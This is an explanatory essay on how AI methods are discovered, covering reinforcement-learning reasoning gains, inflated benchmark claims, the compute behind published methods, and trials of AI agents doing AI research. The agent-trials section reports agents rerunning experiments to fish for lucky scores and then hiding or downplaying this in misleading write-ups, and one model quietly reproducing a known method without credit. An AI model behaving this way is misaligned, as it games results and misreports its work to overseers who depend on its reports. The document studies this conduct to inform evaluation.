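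Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99%. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did, with 128 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions easier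 to sample but had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation from a stronger model could widen that range.

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind the optimizer benchmarks) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and confirmed its reliability with manual checks. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024.

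Guessing cannot explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's answers to the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess will almost never pass every test. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning. The proof fits either view, because the training can only strengthen reasoning the model has already sampled.

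Three studies from September and October 2026 looked more closely at what reinforcement learning changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training on mathematics. The features that grew most concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around the final answer. Adding these features to the base model's activity recovered around 80% of the training gain by the paper's overall estimate, and all of it in the main example. In that example, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format was 5.0% for the base model, 17.5% after training, and 19.2% for the base model with the added features. The scores changed much less when answers were graded only on correctness.

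Du and colleagues also found that the base version of a second small model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that the model had got right only after training. But training the first model for 2,000 more steps raised its accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, so short runs may miss part of what reinforcement learning can do.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from and split each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the combined change from the first two parts. On problems where the trained models had pulled ahead with 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models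 reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. The third part never added more than 2.1 points, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. The starting models could already reason at length, so these results show what a further round of training adds and are little evidence about the first round.

The strongest evidence for new ability comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Its pass@1024 on mathematics tests generally fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also compared the two models' solution strategies on 240 questions, using 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down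 from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

Neither result proves the ability was absent before. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 answers has a 44% chance of missing it. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, pass@1024 rises from 10% to 64%. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing only how often a model picks its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

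The reward has to depend on correctness, at least in some settings. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), models trained on artificial logic problems improved on eight other benchmarks. Training models to imitate correct proofs with the same training budget did not reproduce these gains, and neither did reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness.

These experiments suggest that short reinforcement-learning runs mostly draw out and strengthen abilities the model gained in pretraining, and that longer runs can add new ones, especially on tasks where the base model is weak. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters. AI companies have trained much larger models for longer, and Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

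### Claimed gains that shrank

The success of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 led to many papers proposing improvements to the method. Their baselines were often as weak as those in architecture research, but here mainly because of how researchers tested the models. A popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the random seed gave scores on such small tests a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran many of the tests with 32 samples per problem.

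The table shows AIME 2024 scores, in percent, for three models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

| Model | Claimed | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 28.7 | |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Of these, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust improvement across tests only for DeepScaleR. But its advantage fell from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, which fits the view that training mostly made existing solutions easier to sample. However, one 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher when Tu and colleagues tested it than its developers had reported.

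Models that had not already learned from a reasoning model improved more reliably. Three versions of reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH500, a larger test, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9%. One of the three also raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 28.0%, but its score on AIME 2025 only from 8.7% to 8.8%, a sign of overfitting to the older test.

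Some models had probably seen the older tests during pretraining. When Tu and colleagues showed a Qwen model only the first 80% of each problem's text, it still answered 58% of MATH500 problems correctly, but none of those from AIME 2025.

*Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers, some of which reported gains from random rewards or from no outside reward. One reported a MATH500 score of 49% for its starting model, while other groups had measured about 64%. In several papers, the trained model's reported score was lower than the starting model's score when tested properly. A reader objected that better testing might have raised the trained models' scores too. The three researchers agreed that ideally someone should retest every model in the same way, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released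 the trained models.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave every model a little practice before testing it. Each model practiced on one problem with its answer, then on the test's other questions without answers, where it was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote. An average gap of 27 points between a base model and its fine-tuned versions almost vanished, although a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that the gap came largely from familiarity with the task. But the practice was itself reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that the base model needed only a little reinforcement learning to nearly catch up, not that reinforcement learning was useless.

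These corrections mostly concern later refinements tested on small models. They cast doubt on many new algorithms, but not on the original jump from GPT-4o to o1.

### An old method that needed a strong model

The basic method behind reasoning models is much older than language models. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) bases the current algorithms on a theorem that Sutton and colleagues published in 1999. GRPO's main change was to replace a second network, which estimated how much reward to expect, with the average reward for a group of answers. The method had lacked a pretrained model good enough to produce right answers for it to reward. Scaling supplied those models, and a large share of the gain comes from longer answers. Both facts support the claim that progress came from scaled inputs.

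However, pretraining alone had not given developers a good way to use 30 times as much compute on a question. They could sample a base model hundreds of times, but without an answer key they could not tell which answer was right. A reasoning model is right much more often on its first attempt. For most users that is a new ability, even if one of the base model's thousand attempts already contained the solution. The gains did depend on earlier scaling and on more compute per answer, as the input claim holds, but more chips and data would not have produced them without the change in training.

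Reasoning models support the search claim more than the Transformer did. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better in small runs fell behind in larger ones, and each of their final comparisons took 16,000 hours of chip time. They warn that without reliable ways to predict which methods will scale, progress depends on large experiments that most academics cannot afford. Their curves partly address this problem, since the one fitted to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

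## How new methods were found

The sceptics' second claim is that researchers find new algorithms through trial and error that uses a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments fit that description, but small tests were enough to identify the Transformer and the best text filters. A larger sample of methods, a few case histories and the companies' spending on experiments give a better idea of what is typical.

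### What 36 methods cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations, famous or not, that were used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including ablations, and added up the results. The catalogue also records the combined peak speed of the chips, which matters because a method for spreading a training run across a thousand chips needs a thousand chips to test, though perhaps only for minutes.

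Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of compute. The other 27 ranged from 2 × 10^18 to almost 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and half of the 36 used less than 10^21. The figures in Barnett's appendix add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for all the published experiments, which is half of what Moonshot used for a single training run of Kimi K2.

Among the 27, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers also spent more money. If the trend continues, the median compute for such methods will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. But compute for notable training runs has grown faster, at about 4.1-fold a year. At those rates, the experiments behind a new method shrink about elevenfold in five years relative to the runs that use it. The growth may also reflect the supply of chips more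 than a need for larger experiments, since researchers with more chips ran larger ones.

Barnett asked whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute. A cap at GPT-2's training compute, or at eight Nvidia H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the methods. Barnett thinks even this estimate overstates the effect of caps, because researchers under a cap could run leaner experiments or wait longer for results. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

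Half of the methods need not mean half of the progress, however. Barnett leaves the comparison of cost and value to future work, but Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gain allow a rough version for four methods:

| Method | Compute in the published experiments (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 352 |
| Rotary encoding | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1.44 |
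| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.17 |
| Chinchilla rule | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.7 |

The gains for the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule are extrapolations to about 10^22 FLOP, while the other two come from small models. Even so, the Transformer gave the largest gain and took the least compute to test. The Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as much compute for a far smaller gain. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have blocked them but allowed the Transformer.

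Thirteen of the 36 methods don't change what a model learns. Examples include FlashAttention and ZeRO, which divides the optimizer's memory among many chips. These methods produce mathematically equivalent results with less time or memory, so researchers can show on paper that the model will learn just as well, and need to test only the speed. One of them, PTD-P, needed hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s but hardly any total compute. The sceptics are right that this is engineering, but researchers did not have to train hundreds of models to find out whether these methods worked.

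Seven of the methods came from universities, including AdamW and FlashAttention. Compute was therefore not so scarce that only the largest companies could contribute.

### How four methods came about

The Transformer began as an attempt to avoid recurrent networks, which leave parallel chips idle. Other teams had already built parallel alternatives out of convolutions, but in those networks a signal needs more steps to pass between words that are further apart. Attention was also in use, usually as an addition to a recurrent network. According to the contributions note in "Attention Is All You Need", Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention between the words of a passage. The team justified this by comparing how much arithmetic each kind of layer needs, how much of it can happen in parallel, and how far a signal must travel between two words.

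Some details came from calculation too. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their match score has a variance of d, the length of the key. When d is 64, scores are typically around 8 in size, and a token that scores 8 points more than another gets about 3,000 times the weight. The softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and its gradients almost vanish. Dividing the scores by √d prevents this.

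The team settled other details by experiment. The same note credits Niki Parmar with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". In the published ablations, using one set of queries, keys and values per layer scored 0.9 points lower on the standard translation metric than using the best number of sets, and using too many also lowered the score. Learned codes for word order did about as well as fixed ones made from sine waves. Together, the eight chips used to train all the published models had less than a tenth of the peak speed of one H100.

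SwiGLU fits the sceptics' description much better. Part of each Transformer layer multiplies its input by a matrix, passes the result through a simple function, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU multiplies the input by two matrices, passes one result through a function called Swish, and multiplies the two results together, number by number:

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(xW) × xV

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, compared several versions of the gated linear unit with ordinary layers. The two best lowered the loss by about 2.5% at the same model size. One of them, SwiGLU, uses the Swish function, which came out of an automated search for better functions, although other researchers had already proposed it. Shazeer offered no explanation for why the new layers worked and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Llama 3 uses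 SwiGLU, which its developers could adopt without knowing why it helped.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the Chinchilla rule from over 400 training runs, all meant to answer the single question of how to split a compute budget between model size and text. They estimated the answer in three ways. First, they trained each model size with four lengths of learning-rate schedule and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied the model size within each. Third, they fitted a formula to all the runs. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively.

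Finding the Chinchilla scaling rule was more a matter of measurement than a search through rival ideas. Barnett's figure for the compute this took is less than a fifth of the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Gopher. It must therefore leave out the final Chinchilla model, which used as much compute as Gopher. Checking the rule at full scale thus took over five times as much compute as finding it. Porian and colleagues later got the same exponent with much smaller models by correcting the compute accounting and tuning. Some of the original compute was needed only because researchers did not yet know where Kaplan's mistake lay.

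Lion is an optimizer that a computer found by trial and error. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote AdamW as a short program and let an evolutionary search alter it. The search copied a good program, changed a line or two, tested the result on a small training task, and kept it if it did well. The searches took about 3,000 days of chip time. Winners on small tasks often failed on larger ones, so the team retested the best candidates on progressively larger tasks and stripped out lines that did nothing. What remained was very simple:

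update = sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g)

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

The symbols mean the same as in AdamW. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same distance at each step, and only the direction depends on the gradient. A person could easily have written this rule, and researchers had used the signs of gradients before. Researchers had also given the search its starting program and building blocks.

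### Cases where theory came first

Tuning a very large model usually takes too much compute, so developers would like to tune a small one and reuse its settings. But the best learning rate usually changes with size. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used the behaviour of extremely wide networks to work out how it should change.

Each value inside a network is a sum over n inputs, where n is the network's width. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and the changes tend to reinforce each other, so one training step changes the sum by about n·η. In a network 16 times as wide, the same learning rate causes a change 16 times as large, so the developer should divide the learning rate for those weights by 16. Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model beat the published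 results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and tuning used only 7% as much compute as pretraining.

The theory predicts how the best learning rate changes with width but not the rate itself, so someone still has to search for it on a small model. But algebra replaces much of the trial and error that would use the most compute.

Muon's history also mixes theory with tests. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) showed that many optimizers make the update that lowers the loss fastest for a given limit on the update's size. They differ in how they measure that size. If the limit applies to each weight separately, the best update is the sign of the gradient, as in Lion without the momentum. If the limit applies to how much the update can stretch any input to the layer, the best update is Muon's, which gives every pattern in the gradient equal strength.

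Researchers can use this reasoning to list promising optimizers, but not to determine which of them trains a language model fastest. Keller Jordan and collaborators developed Muon in public contests to train small networks to a fixed score as quickly as possible. For language models, each attempt took less than an hour on eight chips, so they could try many versions. Testing whether Muon would still help in the largest models would take much more compute.

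### Where companies' compute goes

Published experiments look small compared with what AI companies spend. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. The figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from documents they published when they went public.

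| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the estimated cost of one video model, and would be about 12% without it. The OpenAI figure is also rough, because Epoch AI based it on press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess that a reported $1 billion of research compute was half of a two-year cost.

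More recent spending fits the same pattern. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its total, including experiments, was probably higher, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of the company's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, but this figure doesn't show how compute was split between experiments and final training runs.

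The money that doesn't go to final runs pays for trial and error, but also for generating training text and for models that the company never releases. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so they account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

Even so, these budgets would buy far more compute than the published work used. At $2 per chip-hour and a quarter of peak speed, both within the ranges Denain and Wu use, the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final runs would buy about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than a thousand times the compute in all 36 of Barnett's entries combined. If the chips were only a fifth as productive, it would still be more than 200 times. Either published papers miss nearly all of the search for new methods, or companies use most of this compute for something else.

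Researchers use some of their compute to check whether an idea still works in a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas fail in small models but work in large ones. Training on human feedback and reasoning training would both probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2.

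Barnett's catalogue includes two methods that can each be described in a sentence but took a lot of compute to test. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to study a way of training models to fill a gap in the middle of a text, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test it again. Meta researchers used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the largest figure in the catalogue, on training models to predict several tokens at once, and DeepSeek used another 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP on its own version. Most of this compute went into finding out whether the methods were worth adopting.

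This supports part of the search claim. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without a large run, compute limits progress even when ideas are easy to come up with. But a company that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the tests. Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs for this reason. MiniMax seems to fit that prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle whether it is right.

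### The hardware lottery

An idea can succeed in a large run without being better than its rivals, because some ideas suit the available chips better than others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the essential algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them poorly, and the field revived only when people started using graphics chips. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips.

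Hooker's example of a method probably held back by hardware is the capsule network, a computer vision design whose operations run slowly on chips built for large matrix multiplications. A method that runs ten times slower takes ten times as long to test and looks worse when methods are compared by training time. Few people will then work on it or write the software that might make it faster.

The Transformer suited the available hardware partly by design, because its inventors set out to make better use of parallel chips. This fits the sceptics' view that researchers didn't need special insight into intelligence. It fits less well with the claim that they found methods by search, because the team worked out the advantage by counting sequential steps before running any large experiment. The history is also a poor guide to how many good methods exist, since some may have failed only because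 they needed a different chip.

### What the records leave out

Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, which leaves out failed attempts, earlier work that the method built on, and most later tests at larger scale. The Transformer's "countless" variants suggest that developing it took more compute than the 4 × 10^19 FLOP counted. But the total would have to be 2,600 times higher to match Chinchilla's, which is hard to imagine for a team that trained each of its record-setting models on one machine.

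The catalogue also excludes post-training, where reasoning models came from, and everything that companies keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much they withhold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect secrets that would help its competitors move faster. If those secrets include methods, Anthropic believes its methods would be very useful to competitors who can buy the same chips.

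The public record is thinnest for the most recent progress. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Barnett's catalogue ends in December 2024, so it can't show whether new ideas, more compute or better data caused the change.

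Trial and error is also common in sciences that are rich in ideas. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that nitrogen and hydrogen could form ammonia at high pressure. Chemists at the company BASF then tested thousands of materials to find a cheap, durable catalyst, because theory could not predict which would work, but without Haber's process they would have had nothing to test. AI research also depends on both ideas and testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work, with researchers and compute each limiting how useful the other can be.

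A long list of experiments therefore doesn't show that ideas were unimportant or that every experiment was necessary. Barnett's totals are a lower limit on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because the best-funded laboratories had plenty. With less compute, they would probably have run smaller tests, abandoned weak candidates sooner and looked for different kinds of improvement.

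## Trials of AI agents as AI researchers

If researchers find new methods mainly by testing many candidates, AI agents may be able to take over much of the work. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. In some trials, the agent has to improve a number, such as a model's loss. In others, it gets an open research question and must also decide which experiments would answer it. Agents have done far better at improving a number, mostly by recombining methods that people had already found.

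### Improving a score

METR made an early comparison of AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, using 2024 models such as o1-preview. Every agent outperformed the experts when given two hours per problem, but the experts outperformed the best agent when given eight. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts did. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the one they started from, but a few were very good.

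Later systems organise this kind of guessing into a search. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, resembles the evolutionary search that found Lion, except that a language model proposes the changes to a program. An automatic test then scores them. In Andrej Karpathy's simpler autoresearch, an agent edits the training code of a small Transformer, trains it briefly, checks the score and tries again. METR mentions faster chip software from AlphaEvolve and a faster nanochat from autoresearch as contributions that agents made on their own, but classes them as anecdotes.

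Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* is more systematic. It reports 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. Each agent had eight chips, no internet access, and a tuned script that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap between the script and the human record. Its run used about 1,700 hours of chip time and made training 1.21 times as efficient as the script it started with, compared with 1.27 times for the human record.

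None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents found better learning rate schedules, limits on the size of updates, and ways of averaging the weights near the end of training, all similar to published techniques. The starting script already used Muon, which people had developed in an earlier version of the same contest.

Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the best ones were better experimenters. They still worked by trial and error, but careful experimenting takes fewer trials to learn the same thing. Weaker models rejected an idea after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea didn't work. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, went back to failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed components that had stopped helping. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but improved it together.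 Some models noticed that two runs with the same random seed give slightly different losses. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so they used it to detect improvements that ordinary comparisons would miss.

### Beating researchers' ideas

Agents' ideas can also beat those of experienced people when each experiment needs little compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Trying a method took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed,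 combined across several tests so that failing to improve on any one of them made the total zero.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. It also compared the best of roughly 150 methods with a handful of human proposals. If all 150 were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Luck can't explain the whole improvement, though, because the top method for each of the ten problems also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

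In a second experiment, 30 of 60 new runs began with a researcher's idea, and in the other 30 the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. A good first idea seems to matter little when an agent can test another one every half hour.

The agents' methods were conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. Without their literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, although this was a single run.

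Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to self-improvement. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its training for good behaviour. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus scored 65% on the automated safety audit that Sonnet had been optimizing for, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet's data improved Opus's behaviour rather than its ability to do research, so the experiment fell short of full self-improvement.

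### Matching a human invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on.

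Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. By a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method, but it made training much slower, and some of its improvement came from lucky reruns. Correcting for both leaves 15%, which apparently came from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents' write-ups were misleading. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. The write-ups also overstated the importance of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

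Reruns of this kind create the same false gain as the lucky random seeds in architecture research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, and two-thirds of those cases were reruns in the hope of a higher score. In earlier trials, Prime Intellect had seen agents exploit the number of samples, so it accepted a record only if the average of eight runs with fixed seeds beat the target by a margin. A developer that relies on automated researchers will need similar checks, which take up some of the compute meant for the agents' research.

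Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task, but both had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result even with the idea available to them, which suggests that careful implementation was also a bottleneck.

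The test doesn't show whether the agents did worse than a typical human team, because Epoch AI compared them with one successful paper and no human team attempted the same task with the same budget. Most attempts to improve post-training don't produce a method worth copying. If only one team in ten would have found something as good as SDPO, a typical team would have failed this test too.

Even so, the result shows that a clear score does not guarantee success. Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve and plenty of compute, just like those in the speedrun. The speedrun agents probably did better because they could make progress by combining small, mostly known improvements, while matching SDPO took one substantial change that Epoch AI's agents did not think of.

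### Do agents only tune hyperparameters?

Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do more than adjust settings. Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to find a network that recognises collisions in dashcam videos. Li sorted 838 of the later experiments by architecture. Differences between architectures accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and differences in settings within an architecture accounted for 6%.

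That figure shows that architecture mattered for this task, but it is weak evidence of how the agents searched, because someone choosing designs at random could get the same result. Li's check on a second set of videos used random designs instead of the agents, and architecture accounted for 75% of the variation there. The 94% also depends on how many experiments each architecture received. In a sample with ten experiments from each, the share fell to 50%.

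The agents mostly chose from a prepared list of six pretrained networks for reading the images, five ways of combining information over time and four ways of summarising it. Their most valuable choice was V-JEPA 2, the network on the list that had been pretrained on video. All of the 100 best results used it, though the agents spent the first ten days on networks made for still images. They went beyond the list once, by combining three of the pretrained networks, and the best of these designs ranked tenth.

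Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents had scored 0.985 and random search 0.965. But Li started counting the agents' experiments only after people had fixed the last of several software bugs. By then the agents could draw on thousands of earlier results, while random search started with none. Elsewhere, Li gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

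The agents didn't notice the bugs in the software, which had silently ignored some of their choices, including the loss function, and had scored thousands of experiments on the wrong data. People fixed the bugs, and Li attributes most of the improvement over the full 27 days to those fixes. The experiment therefore shows agents making sensible choices among known components, but still needing people to check that the experiments tested what they were meant to.

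### Open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research with no score to optimize. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was how to describe and control a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples. The agent, based on Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for language model use and a separate budget for chips. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

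The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with promising hypotheses, much like those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

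The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send drafts to other AI systems for review, and those reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better study. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have seemed just as good at recognising weak research.

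Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software is less likely to explain them.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a November benchmark, also requires agents to plan their own research, including the experiments and measures of success. Five models had 12 hours and access to Nvidia H100 chips for each of 25 machine-learning challenges, and all five fell below the target.

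### Choosing between ideas

The failures in open research could come from poor judgement about which ideas are worth testing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgement by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a rerun Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored close to chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

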